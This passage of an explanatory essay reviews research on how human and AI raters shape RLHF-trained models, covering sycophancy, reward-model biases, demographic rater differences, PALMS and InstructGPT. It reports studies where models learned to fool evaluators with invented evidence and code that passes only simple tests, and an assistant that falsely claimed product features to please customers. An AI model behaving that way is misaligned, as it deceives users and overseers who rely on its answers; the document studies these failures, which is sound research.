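Much of the apparent preference for flattery in Anthropic's data is agreement with users who were right. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could still learn to favor agreement whether or not the user is right. The Chatbot Arena data is more worrying because voters favored agreement most strongly when the moral claim was invalid. A language model graded all these responses, but it matched human graders on about 92% of test items.

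The voters on Chatbot Arena also write the prompts, so some may have been rewarding agreement with their own views. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. The table doesn't settle this, because Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote their own messages but showed little preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, and because the datasets differ in topics, response models and instructions.

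### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) suggests that RLHF can teach models to fool the people who check their answers. The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For each task, people then judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF.

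In the QuALITY reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students recruited on Upwork, had 3 minutes per question. In the APPS programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had 10 minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers to the reading questions from readers who had no time limit, and knew which programs were correct from an average of 34 tests per program.

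The researchers trained the models without using the evaluators' verdicts. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

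| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

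After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Carelessness by the evaluators doesn't explain the result, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

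In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) identify serious problems with this experiment. The code cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passage. Because the language model could seldom work out the right answer and the reward models could not recognize it, the language model could learn almost nothing except persuasiveness. When the critics re-ran the original setup with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

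They then gave both models the full passage and switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full text. But even with the cuts, accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

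According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters often can't check long documents either. That is true of some raters, but the 2024 paper doesn't mention the limits and presents its setup as standard practice. Chandna's team re-tested only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. In the programming task, the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. The original false positives still show that people can miss errors in answers optimized to look right, but they are a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

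The critics accept the general risk, and say that optimizing for users' feedback has already caused such behavior in released products. The best-known case is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a similar effect in a simulated shop, where an assistant described the cheapest of three products to a customer who wanted a particular feature. When Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature, RLHF for immediate user satisfaction raised the rate at which it claimed the product had it from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

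Missing information can't explain that second increase. The researchers also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth, not become confused about it. Customers who give their rating before the product arrives reward good news even if it is false.

### How reward models exaggerate raters' tastes

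Surface features such as length can mislead a reward model even when every fact in a response is right. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) varied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness one at a time to measure their separate effects. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to each one to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, which made the comparison fairer. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

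The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, so the two disagreed only about 13% of the time. The reward models chose sycophantic versions slightly less often than people did, but often on different questions, so the two still disagreed about 41% of the time. Larger language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

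The preference data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters preferred the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. But people mostly disliked jargon when the researchers added it to an otherwise similar answer. In ordinary data, jargon may come with other qualities that raters value, such as depth. A reward model that uses jargon as a sign of those qualities will keep rewarding it when they are absent, and can therefore learn a preference that its raters never had.

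To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and trained the models to keep preferring the chosen response. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
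|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the changes in disagreement are small and could be due to chance. The correction reduced the preference for structure even though people shared it, because a feature always counts as bad in the new pairs. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely dropped.

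### Bad labels in one specialty

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether unreliable medical ratings would spoil only a model's medical answers. They used two open reward models whose developers had trained them on 26 million preference pairs, and trained copies of each on 1,000 further pairs about medicine or about finance. In every new pair, a harmful answer was labeled as better than a sound one of similar length. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure during a fever. The harmful answer tells the parent that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, while the sound one says that a professional should see the child that day to rule out something like meningitis.

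The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight subjects. Before the extra training, the reward model based on Llama never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on the medical pairs, it did so in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other subjects, ranging from 55% for relationships to 100% for home safety. After training on the financial pairs, it did so in 97.3%.

A comparison model learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. It scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of all pairs, so most of the spread of harmful preferences came from what the bad labels rewarded rather than from narrow training itself. It still preferred the harmful answer in 22.2% of the medical pairs. The politer answers in its training data also tended to be less specific, so learning to prefer reassuring answers may have made it less accurate.

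The damage was smaller on questions that were not requests for practical advice, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Across eight open-ended questions, the medical version preferred harmful answers 16.9% of the time and the financial version 36.9%. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the general test, the two lost only about 5 points overall but 11.0 and 6.6 points on safety, so a company that looked only at the overall score could easily miss the problem.

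Bad labels in one specialty can therefore undo good labels in another. A reward model might learn sound preferences about leases from careful lawyers, and a later batch of bad medical labels could reverse them. Checking medical answers alone would not reveal this. But Puri and Prakash tested an extreme case in which the new data consisted entirely of wrong medical labels. Real raters would get many medical pairs right, and other specialists' labels would counteract the errors. After about the first 160 medical pairs, the model still preferred the harmful answer in only 8.1% of test pairs. No one has established what share of bad labels would cause the reversal in a mixed dataset.

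Puri and Prakash didn't train a language model with the altered reward models, so it is also uncertain how much the damage would affect a finished assistant. They did train language models directly on the same pairs with DPO. With the medical pairs, the Llama model's preference for harmful answers, measured by the probability it assigned to them, rose from 24.8% to 66.8%, but the Qwen model's rose only from 22.5% to 30.0%. None of 800 answers that DPO-trained models wrote to the open-ended questions counted as misaligned.

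### Would experts prevent these failures?

Perfect judgment would prevent many of these problems. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with the true verdict as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than before. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling on the hardest misconceptions, with a model instructed to be sycophantic. When Claude 2's reward model picked the best of 4,096 responses, about 75% of the winners were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25%, presumably because none of the 4,096 responses to the remaining misconceptions told the truth.

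Real experts fall short of that standard. Wen and colleagues describe their evaluators as experts, whom they screened, trained and paid more for correct verdicts. The programmers all had experience with Python, but nine of the ten made more errors judging the model's output after RLHF than before. More skill or more time might have helped, but the researchers varied neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

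Experts also wouldn't have to be perfect. In the simple ibuprofen example, a modest improvement in raters' accuracy would reverse the direction of training. Agreement grew because raters chose it 62% of the time. If pharmacists chose it 45% of the time, they would still be wrong in nearly half of the comparisons, but the correction would have the higher reward. With τ at 0.5, training would then reduce agreement from 30% to 22% instead of raising it to 54%.

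Some of the improvements needed no new raters. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages, accuracy rose to 72%, even though the reward still came from a model of ordinary people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation their reward model was scoring, and the model's choices became less sycophantic, though still less truthful than the ideal judge's. In both cases, the reward model had learned something useful from its raters that the original setup did not use.

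Expertise protects less against surface tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology. They agreed with one another more than the non-experts did on the other features, which suggests that specialists can recognize a vague answer in their own field. But if the answers specialists prefer also contain more technical terms, a reward model trained on those preferences could learn to reward jargon.

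Rubrics can cause similar problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using an AI judge whose rubrics emphasized qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. The model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasized those qualities. The researchers chose qualities likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, so a typical rubric would probably do less harm. Still, an expert who asks for a supportive bedside manner may get a model that is less likely to tell patients they are wrong.

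## Training experiments that change who does the rating

The clearest way to learn how much raters matter is to change only the raters and keep the starting model and training method fixed. Few experiments do this, and most of those compare demographic groups or individuals rather than experts and non-experts.

### How ratings differ between groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people through the research platform Prolific, including 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, many of them hostile. The responses came from a small model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Raters used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree",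 to judge whether each response was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful.

This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality across 1,761 responses. On average, three people rated each response, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

The researchers report that men found the responses 18% less toxic than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82 and is not a gap in scores. If 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, this ratio implies that about 35% of men would. The table converts the main results in the same way.

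| Quality | Raters compared | Odds ratio for agreeing | If 40% of the second group agree, share of the first group who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men and women | 0.82 | 35% |
| Stereotyped | Men and women | 0.79 | 35% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 | 46% |
| Emotionally aware | Black and White raters | 1.44 | 49% |
| Sensitive | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 | 46% |
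| Sensitive | Black and White raters | 1.58 | 51% |

German and American raters did not differ significantly on any quality. On helpfulness, the only significant difference was that people aged 51 to 60 gave lower ratings than the youngest group. The researchers tested 70 demographic differences and found seven that were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce three or four. Of the seven, the gap between Black and White raters on sensitivity is among the best supported, and the gap between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness (p = 0.01) is the least well supported.

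Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within every group the researchers compared. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore does little to help predict how that person will rate a particular response.

### From ratings to trained models

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. The intervals below are approximate, calculated from the reported p-values.

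| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.012 to +0.086 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.019 to +0.073 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 |

These effects are small. Tuning on liberals' ratings produced about five more emotionally aware responses per hundred than tuning on conservatives' ratings. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and the difference between tuning on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that. Tuning on a group's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and tuning on its emotional awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity.

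Black and conservative raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. This can happen because DPO trains a model on which of two responses a group rated higher, not on how high its scores were. The difference between the models must therefore come from how each group ranked the responses, or from chance.

The scores also depend on who judges the responses. If Black raters' idea of emotional awareness differs somewhat from GPT-4o-mini's, a model that learned their idea perfectly would lose points for it. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time, but the study did not ask Black or conservative raters which tuned model they preferred. The results show that the models differ, but not which one serves each group better.

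The samples are also small. The study had 138 Black participants, who could supply at most 690 ratings of each quality, and 208 conservatives, even counting those who called themselves "rather conservative". Repeating the comparison on seven models makes the result less dependent on any one model, but all seven learned from the same few hundred people. A different group of 138 Black raters might have produced a different gap, so the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals in the table.

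In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. They asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended with high school as for people with at least a bachelor's degree. Gender and race made no significant difference to personal opinions.

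The researchers then trained classifiers on different groups' labels. Because they had too few personal opinions, they used the crowdworkers' guesses about what the average American would say. The classifiers differed measurably, but a group's own classifier usually did not predict that group best. One trained on people under 38 predicted older people's answers with 62.9% accuracy, while one trained on older people managed 59.1%. (Guessing would score 50%.)

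Lerner and colleagues also combined the classifiers for the groups by giving each one an equal vote. This beat a single classifier trained on everyone's labels for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and was significantly worse for none. They suggest that equal votes make up for small groups' lack of labels. But a vote among several classifiers is usually more accurate than one classifier anyway, so a fairer test would compare the group vote with a vote among classifiers trained on random groups of people.

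### Keeping disagreement or taking a vote

When raters disagree about a response, a company has to decide how to use their ratings. Ali and colleagues tried five methods of doing this with the toxicity ratings.

| Method | Labels kept | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three per response | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | One per response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | One per response | −0.158 |
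| Use one rater's score | One per response | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | One each for about 15% of responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal and that inclusive methods make models safer. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many labels. Training on only the unanimous ratings gave the worst results, but that dataset was also by far the smallest.

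Averaging the scores did nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves one label per response and no trace of who dissented. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that minority views improved the models. Majority voting probably did badly because three people using a five-point scale can easily choose three different scores. The random tie-break then picks one person's score, which would explain why voting did little better than using a single rater. A company with few raters per response would do better to avoid voting on a fine scale.

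### A separate reward model for each researcher

A developer can train a separate reward model for each person instead of pooling everyone's ratings. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for research ideas in *TIGER*. They took 400 requests that users had sent to an idea-generating service and had language models propose five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them. The team trained a copy of the same 27-billion-parameter model on each researcher's ratings for 320 requests and tested it on the other 80.

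The test was to predict which of two ideas a researcher had rated higher:

| Whose ratings | Model trained on PhD 1 | Model trained on PhD 2 | Models trained on AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Each researcher's own model predicted their ratings best, by 1.9 percentage points for PhD 1 and 5.3 for PhD 2. Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gaps, but their intervals for AI raters extend about three points either way. If the human gaps are about as uncertain, the one for PhD 2 is probably real and the one for PhD 1 could be chance. Both are probably slightly too large, because the team measured them on the same 80 requests it used to choose the version of each model that best predicted its own rater.

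Most of what a reward model learned from one researcher also applied to the other. Models trained on AI ratings predicted the two researchers' ratings much less well, though part of that gap may come from the literature review that only those models received.

The AI raters were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. A model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's choices 91.3% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the model trained on Gemini's own ratings. The Terra-trained model was only 0.5 points better than the Haiku-trained model at predicting Terra's choices. The clearest gap was in predicting Haiku's choices, where the Haiku-trained model beat the Terra-trained model by 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 12.5).

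The team then used each reward model to tune a small language model that writes ideas. PhD 1 preferred ideas from the model tuned for them over GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce results at least this high 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. Comparing against GPT-4.1 is also the wrong way to test personal taste. It would be better to compare against the model tuned for the other researcher, but only the AI raters made that kind of comparison. They preferred their own model's ideas in 63% to 97% of 30 comparisons each.

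Even for AI raters, penalties for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work affected preferences more than training on the rater's personal taste. Terra preferred the full version to one trained without those penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to one trained without Terra's reward model in 51 of 76.

### When raters have nothing to choose between

Varied raters can teach a model little if the responses they see are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, religious raters can't express their preference, even if the company hires many of them.

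To see how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses written to reflect different values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. Nearly all of these responses favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. A set of four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

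Fine-tuning models towards a given value worked much better with the more varied responses. Models trained on ordinary responses barely changed, beating their starting versions about half the time, while those trained on varied responses won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from these responses but not what they would learn from human raters.

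Zhang and colleagues used the same method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers could train models on different groups' judgments on the same prompts. This would remove one source of chance variation from comparisons like Ali's.

### Letting the public write the principles

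People can also influence training without rating anything. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model compares responses using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and its choices replace raters' labels. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained one model with the company's principles and another with principles from the public.

They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was

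P(agree in the first group) × P(agree in the second group),

and the cutoff was about 0.72. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.475 and fails. If the first group makes up 65% of voters, that statement fails even though 79% of people support it.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule protects a minority only if it is large and distinct enough to form its own group. If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 and passes, even if the other 10% all belong to one religion and object strongly.

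In a test of stereotyping, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. The two did about equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to recast the question in a positive light where the other model refused. These results are encouraging, but only one model was trained on each constitution, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle.

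Public and company views may not differ much. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people around the world largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

### Representative raters or experts

None of these experiments trained one model on experts' labels and another on lay people's, so the choice between the two kinds of labels still rests largely on argument.

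The best case for representative raters starts from what Coyne calls authority. People who will live with decisions such as how blunt a model should be, or how far it should defer to a user's religion, have a claim to help make them. Experts bring their own values. In Lerner's study, people with degrees had different views about fairness from people without them, so a company that hires only graduates changes the values in its data as well as the knowledge. Experts also disagree among themselves, as the three psychiatrists did, so a company that picks one also picks that person's philosophy. Representative raters may even know more than experts about some harms, because people who have suffered a harm are well placed to recognize it.

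The best argument for expert raters still gives the public's wishes full weight. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, imagine a member of the public, Alice, who compares responses to someone in a medical crisis. Alice wants the person to survive and picks the response she thinks will help. If she is wrong about the medicine, her label works against her own wishes, and a doctor's label would serve them better. If most people share her mistake, labels from a representative sample will accurately record that mistake and train the model to act against the public's wishes.

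These arguments are about different questions and conflict only when one label has to settle both. Suppose a man asks whether he can stop taking a blood-pressure tablet that makes him tired. Response A understates his risk of a stroke but leaves the decision to him. Response B gets the risk right but orders him to keep taking the tablet. Most of the public picks A because they like to make their own decisions and can't see the error. Most pharmacists see the error and pick B. Giving the pharmacists' ratings extra weight teaches the model to state the risk correctly but also to give orders, while counting everyone's ratings equally teaches it to leave the decision to the man but understate his risk.

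Coyne's remedy removes this conflict by having raters judge each quality separately. Members of the public who want the man to have the right figure then have good reason to let the pharmacists judge the stroke risk, while the pharmacists' judgments of tone count no more than anyone else's. The company may also find that it needs a third response that gives the right risk without giving orders, since neither of the original two does both.

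Konya and colleagues tried a version of this division for mental health. About 600 Americans helped write and vote on objectives, and seven mental health experts wrote rules for achieving them. The experts also revised the objectives before the final vote, so the separation was incomplete. Public support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%, compared with 76% for a policy on the same subject from an earlier process that did not separate objectives from rules. A language model then scored 65 responses against the rules, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with experts' judgments of whether the responses met the objectives. The researchers did not train a model on these scores.

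People agree more readily on broad objectives than on choices between them. Almost everyone wants the man with the tablets to be safe and free to decide, but many will disagree about what the model should do if a gentle answer leads more patients to stop treatment. Pharmacists can estimate how many would stop and how many strokes would follow. How many strokes would justify a firmer tone is a question of values, but the public needs the pharmacists' estimate to answer it sensibly.

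## Training experiments that compare curated data with web text

Feedback from experts or the public matters only to the extent that it changes what a model has already learned from web text, and that earlier training is much larger. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

No one builds an assistant from curated feedback alone, so experiments compare a base model with the same model after further training on curated data. A fair comparison requires researchers to define their measure of bias and change nothing except the curated data. This is hard because any extra training alters a model, so a good control is another copy of the base model, trained for as long on ordinary text in the same format. Audits of released chatbots for political opinions or dialect prejudice describe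 what users get, but they can't isolate the effect of curated data because companies change many things between the base model and the product.

### Eighty written answers

An early OpenAI experiment used a similar design. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on just 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. They first set out positions on eight sensitive topics, guided by US and international human rights law. One was that the model should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards of it. A professional writer then wrote answers that fitted the positions. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as San Francisco's housing shortage, and ten covered topics the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. Like the copies of GPT-4o tuned on novelists'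 books, the model learned by imitating chosen text, not from ratings.

As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. They asked every model 40 test questions on the sensitive topics, three times each. Software estimated how likely readers were to find each answer toxic. Three people rated how well each answer matched the positions, without knowing which model had written it.

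At every size, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the models tuned on the 80 answers were less toxic on average than the originals. The control models fell in between. Toxicity fell most in the largest model, which was the most toxic before tuning and the least toxic after. Human ratings also improved on all eight topics, even though 34 of the 40 test questions resembled nothing in the training set. Most scores on general tests of ability changed by less than one percentage point.

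The evaluators scored answers against the same positions that the writer had followed, so the human ratings show that the models learned those positions, not that they became unbiased. The control passages, unlike the curated data and the test, were not questions and answers, so some of the curated models' advantage may come from learning to answer a question in a measured tone.

A third test had no target positions. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases such as "She was very" 800 times each and found the most common descriptive word for each social group. These are some of the results from models of various sizes:

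| Group | Before tuning | After tuning on the 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | "Mom", "Breasts" | "Independent", "Tomboy" |
| Muslims | "Brotherhood" | "Heterosexual" |
| Jews | "Holocaust" | "Intelligence" |
| Black people | "Thug" | "All American", "Political" |
| White people | "Supremacy" | "Canadians" |

Most of the new words are less hostile, but Solaiman and Dennison point out that several are stereotypes of another kind. Some of the smaller tuned models also still associated Muslims with terrorism. The most common word is a crude measure, since a stereotype could drop to second place and still appear often. The control models still produced derogatory words for Black and Jewish people, so well-written text alone was not enough to remove these associations.

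The 80 answers had a surprisingly large effect. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that GPT-3 was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data. On this view, the curated answers made the model more likely to use one of the many ways of talking about beauty or religion already in its web data, rather than teaching it a new one. The researchers warn that the method may therefore work poorly for cultures that are rare in web text.

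### What InstructGPT's feedback changed

A year later, InstructGPT used far more feedback, but its raters did not focus on bias. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the training data.

The table compares four versions of the 175-billion-parameter model. Toxicity runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For stereotypes, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the mechanic who has finished a repair is "he" or "she". They measured the model's uncertainty between the two with

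entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of one sentence relative to the other. An entropy of 1 means that the model has no preference, and 0 means that it is certain.

| Test and instruction | GPT-3 | Trained on demonstrations only | InstructGPT without web text mixed in | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
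| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Gender pairs (Winogender), no instruction | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Gender pairs, told to be respectful | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.696 |
| Social group pairs (CrowS-Pairs), no instruction | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| Social group pairs, told to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

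When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. With no instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic. Feedback that prioritized helpfulness had trained it to follow instructions, so users could more easily make its output either less or more toxic.

Without an instruction, InstructGPT scored almost the same as GPT-3 on the stereotype tests. When told to be respectful, it became more certain of its choices. Its entropy on the social group pairs was 0.243, against GPT-3's 0.362, which for a single pair is equivalent to a 96–4 split rather than 93–7. Entropy doesn't show which sentence a model prefers, so a model that is sure the mechanic is a woman gets the same score as one equally sure the mechanic is a man. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in which sentences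 the models favored, so the tests give no evidence that feedback reduced stereotyping and only weak evidence that it increased it.

The third column of figures shows how web text can offset the effect of feedback. OpenAI mixed random passages of GPT-3's pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to stop the model from losing abilities. Feedback without these passages lowered entropy on both stereotype tests, but when they were included and the prompt had no instruction, entropy was within 0.003 of GPT-3's level. The passages seem to have preserved the model's pattern of preferences as well as its abilities.

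Feedback reduced popular misconceptions much more. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often answer with a myth, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3 answered 28% of them truthfully and InstructGPT 71%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 25% to 69%, so evasive answers can't explain the increase. However, the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. Web text contains both the myths and their corrections, and a larger model has probably learned more of the corrections, so it gives raters more truthful answers to reward.

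### The same feedback on different base models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) kept the feedback the same and varied the base model instead. If feedback alone set a reward model's values, reward models trained on the same preference pairs would have the same values whichever base model they started from.

The researchers used a method called exhaustive token search. A token is a word or part of a word, and every language model has a fixed list of them. They gave a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score each token on the list as the answer. This reveals the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling. In an earlier study, the group tried this on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's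 Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues took ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, and wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled, which covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). On questions about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. On questions about the worst thing, these differences reversed, so the models were not just responding to how common or familiar the words were.

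The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Comparisons on five moral themes also showed differences, but less consistent ones. The Llama models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma models did whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which is hard to interpret as a value.

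### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

These ten models had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same split in the underlying language models. They found it in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models assigned to the dictionary's nouns, both in the versions the companies had tuned and in those that were only pretrained.

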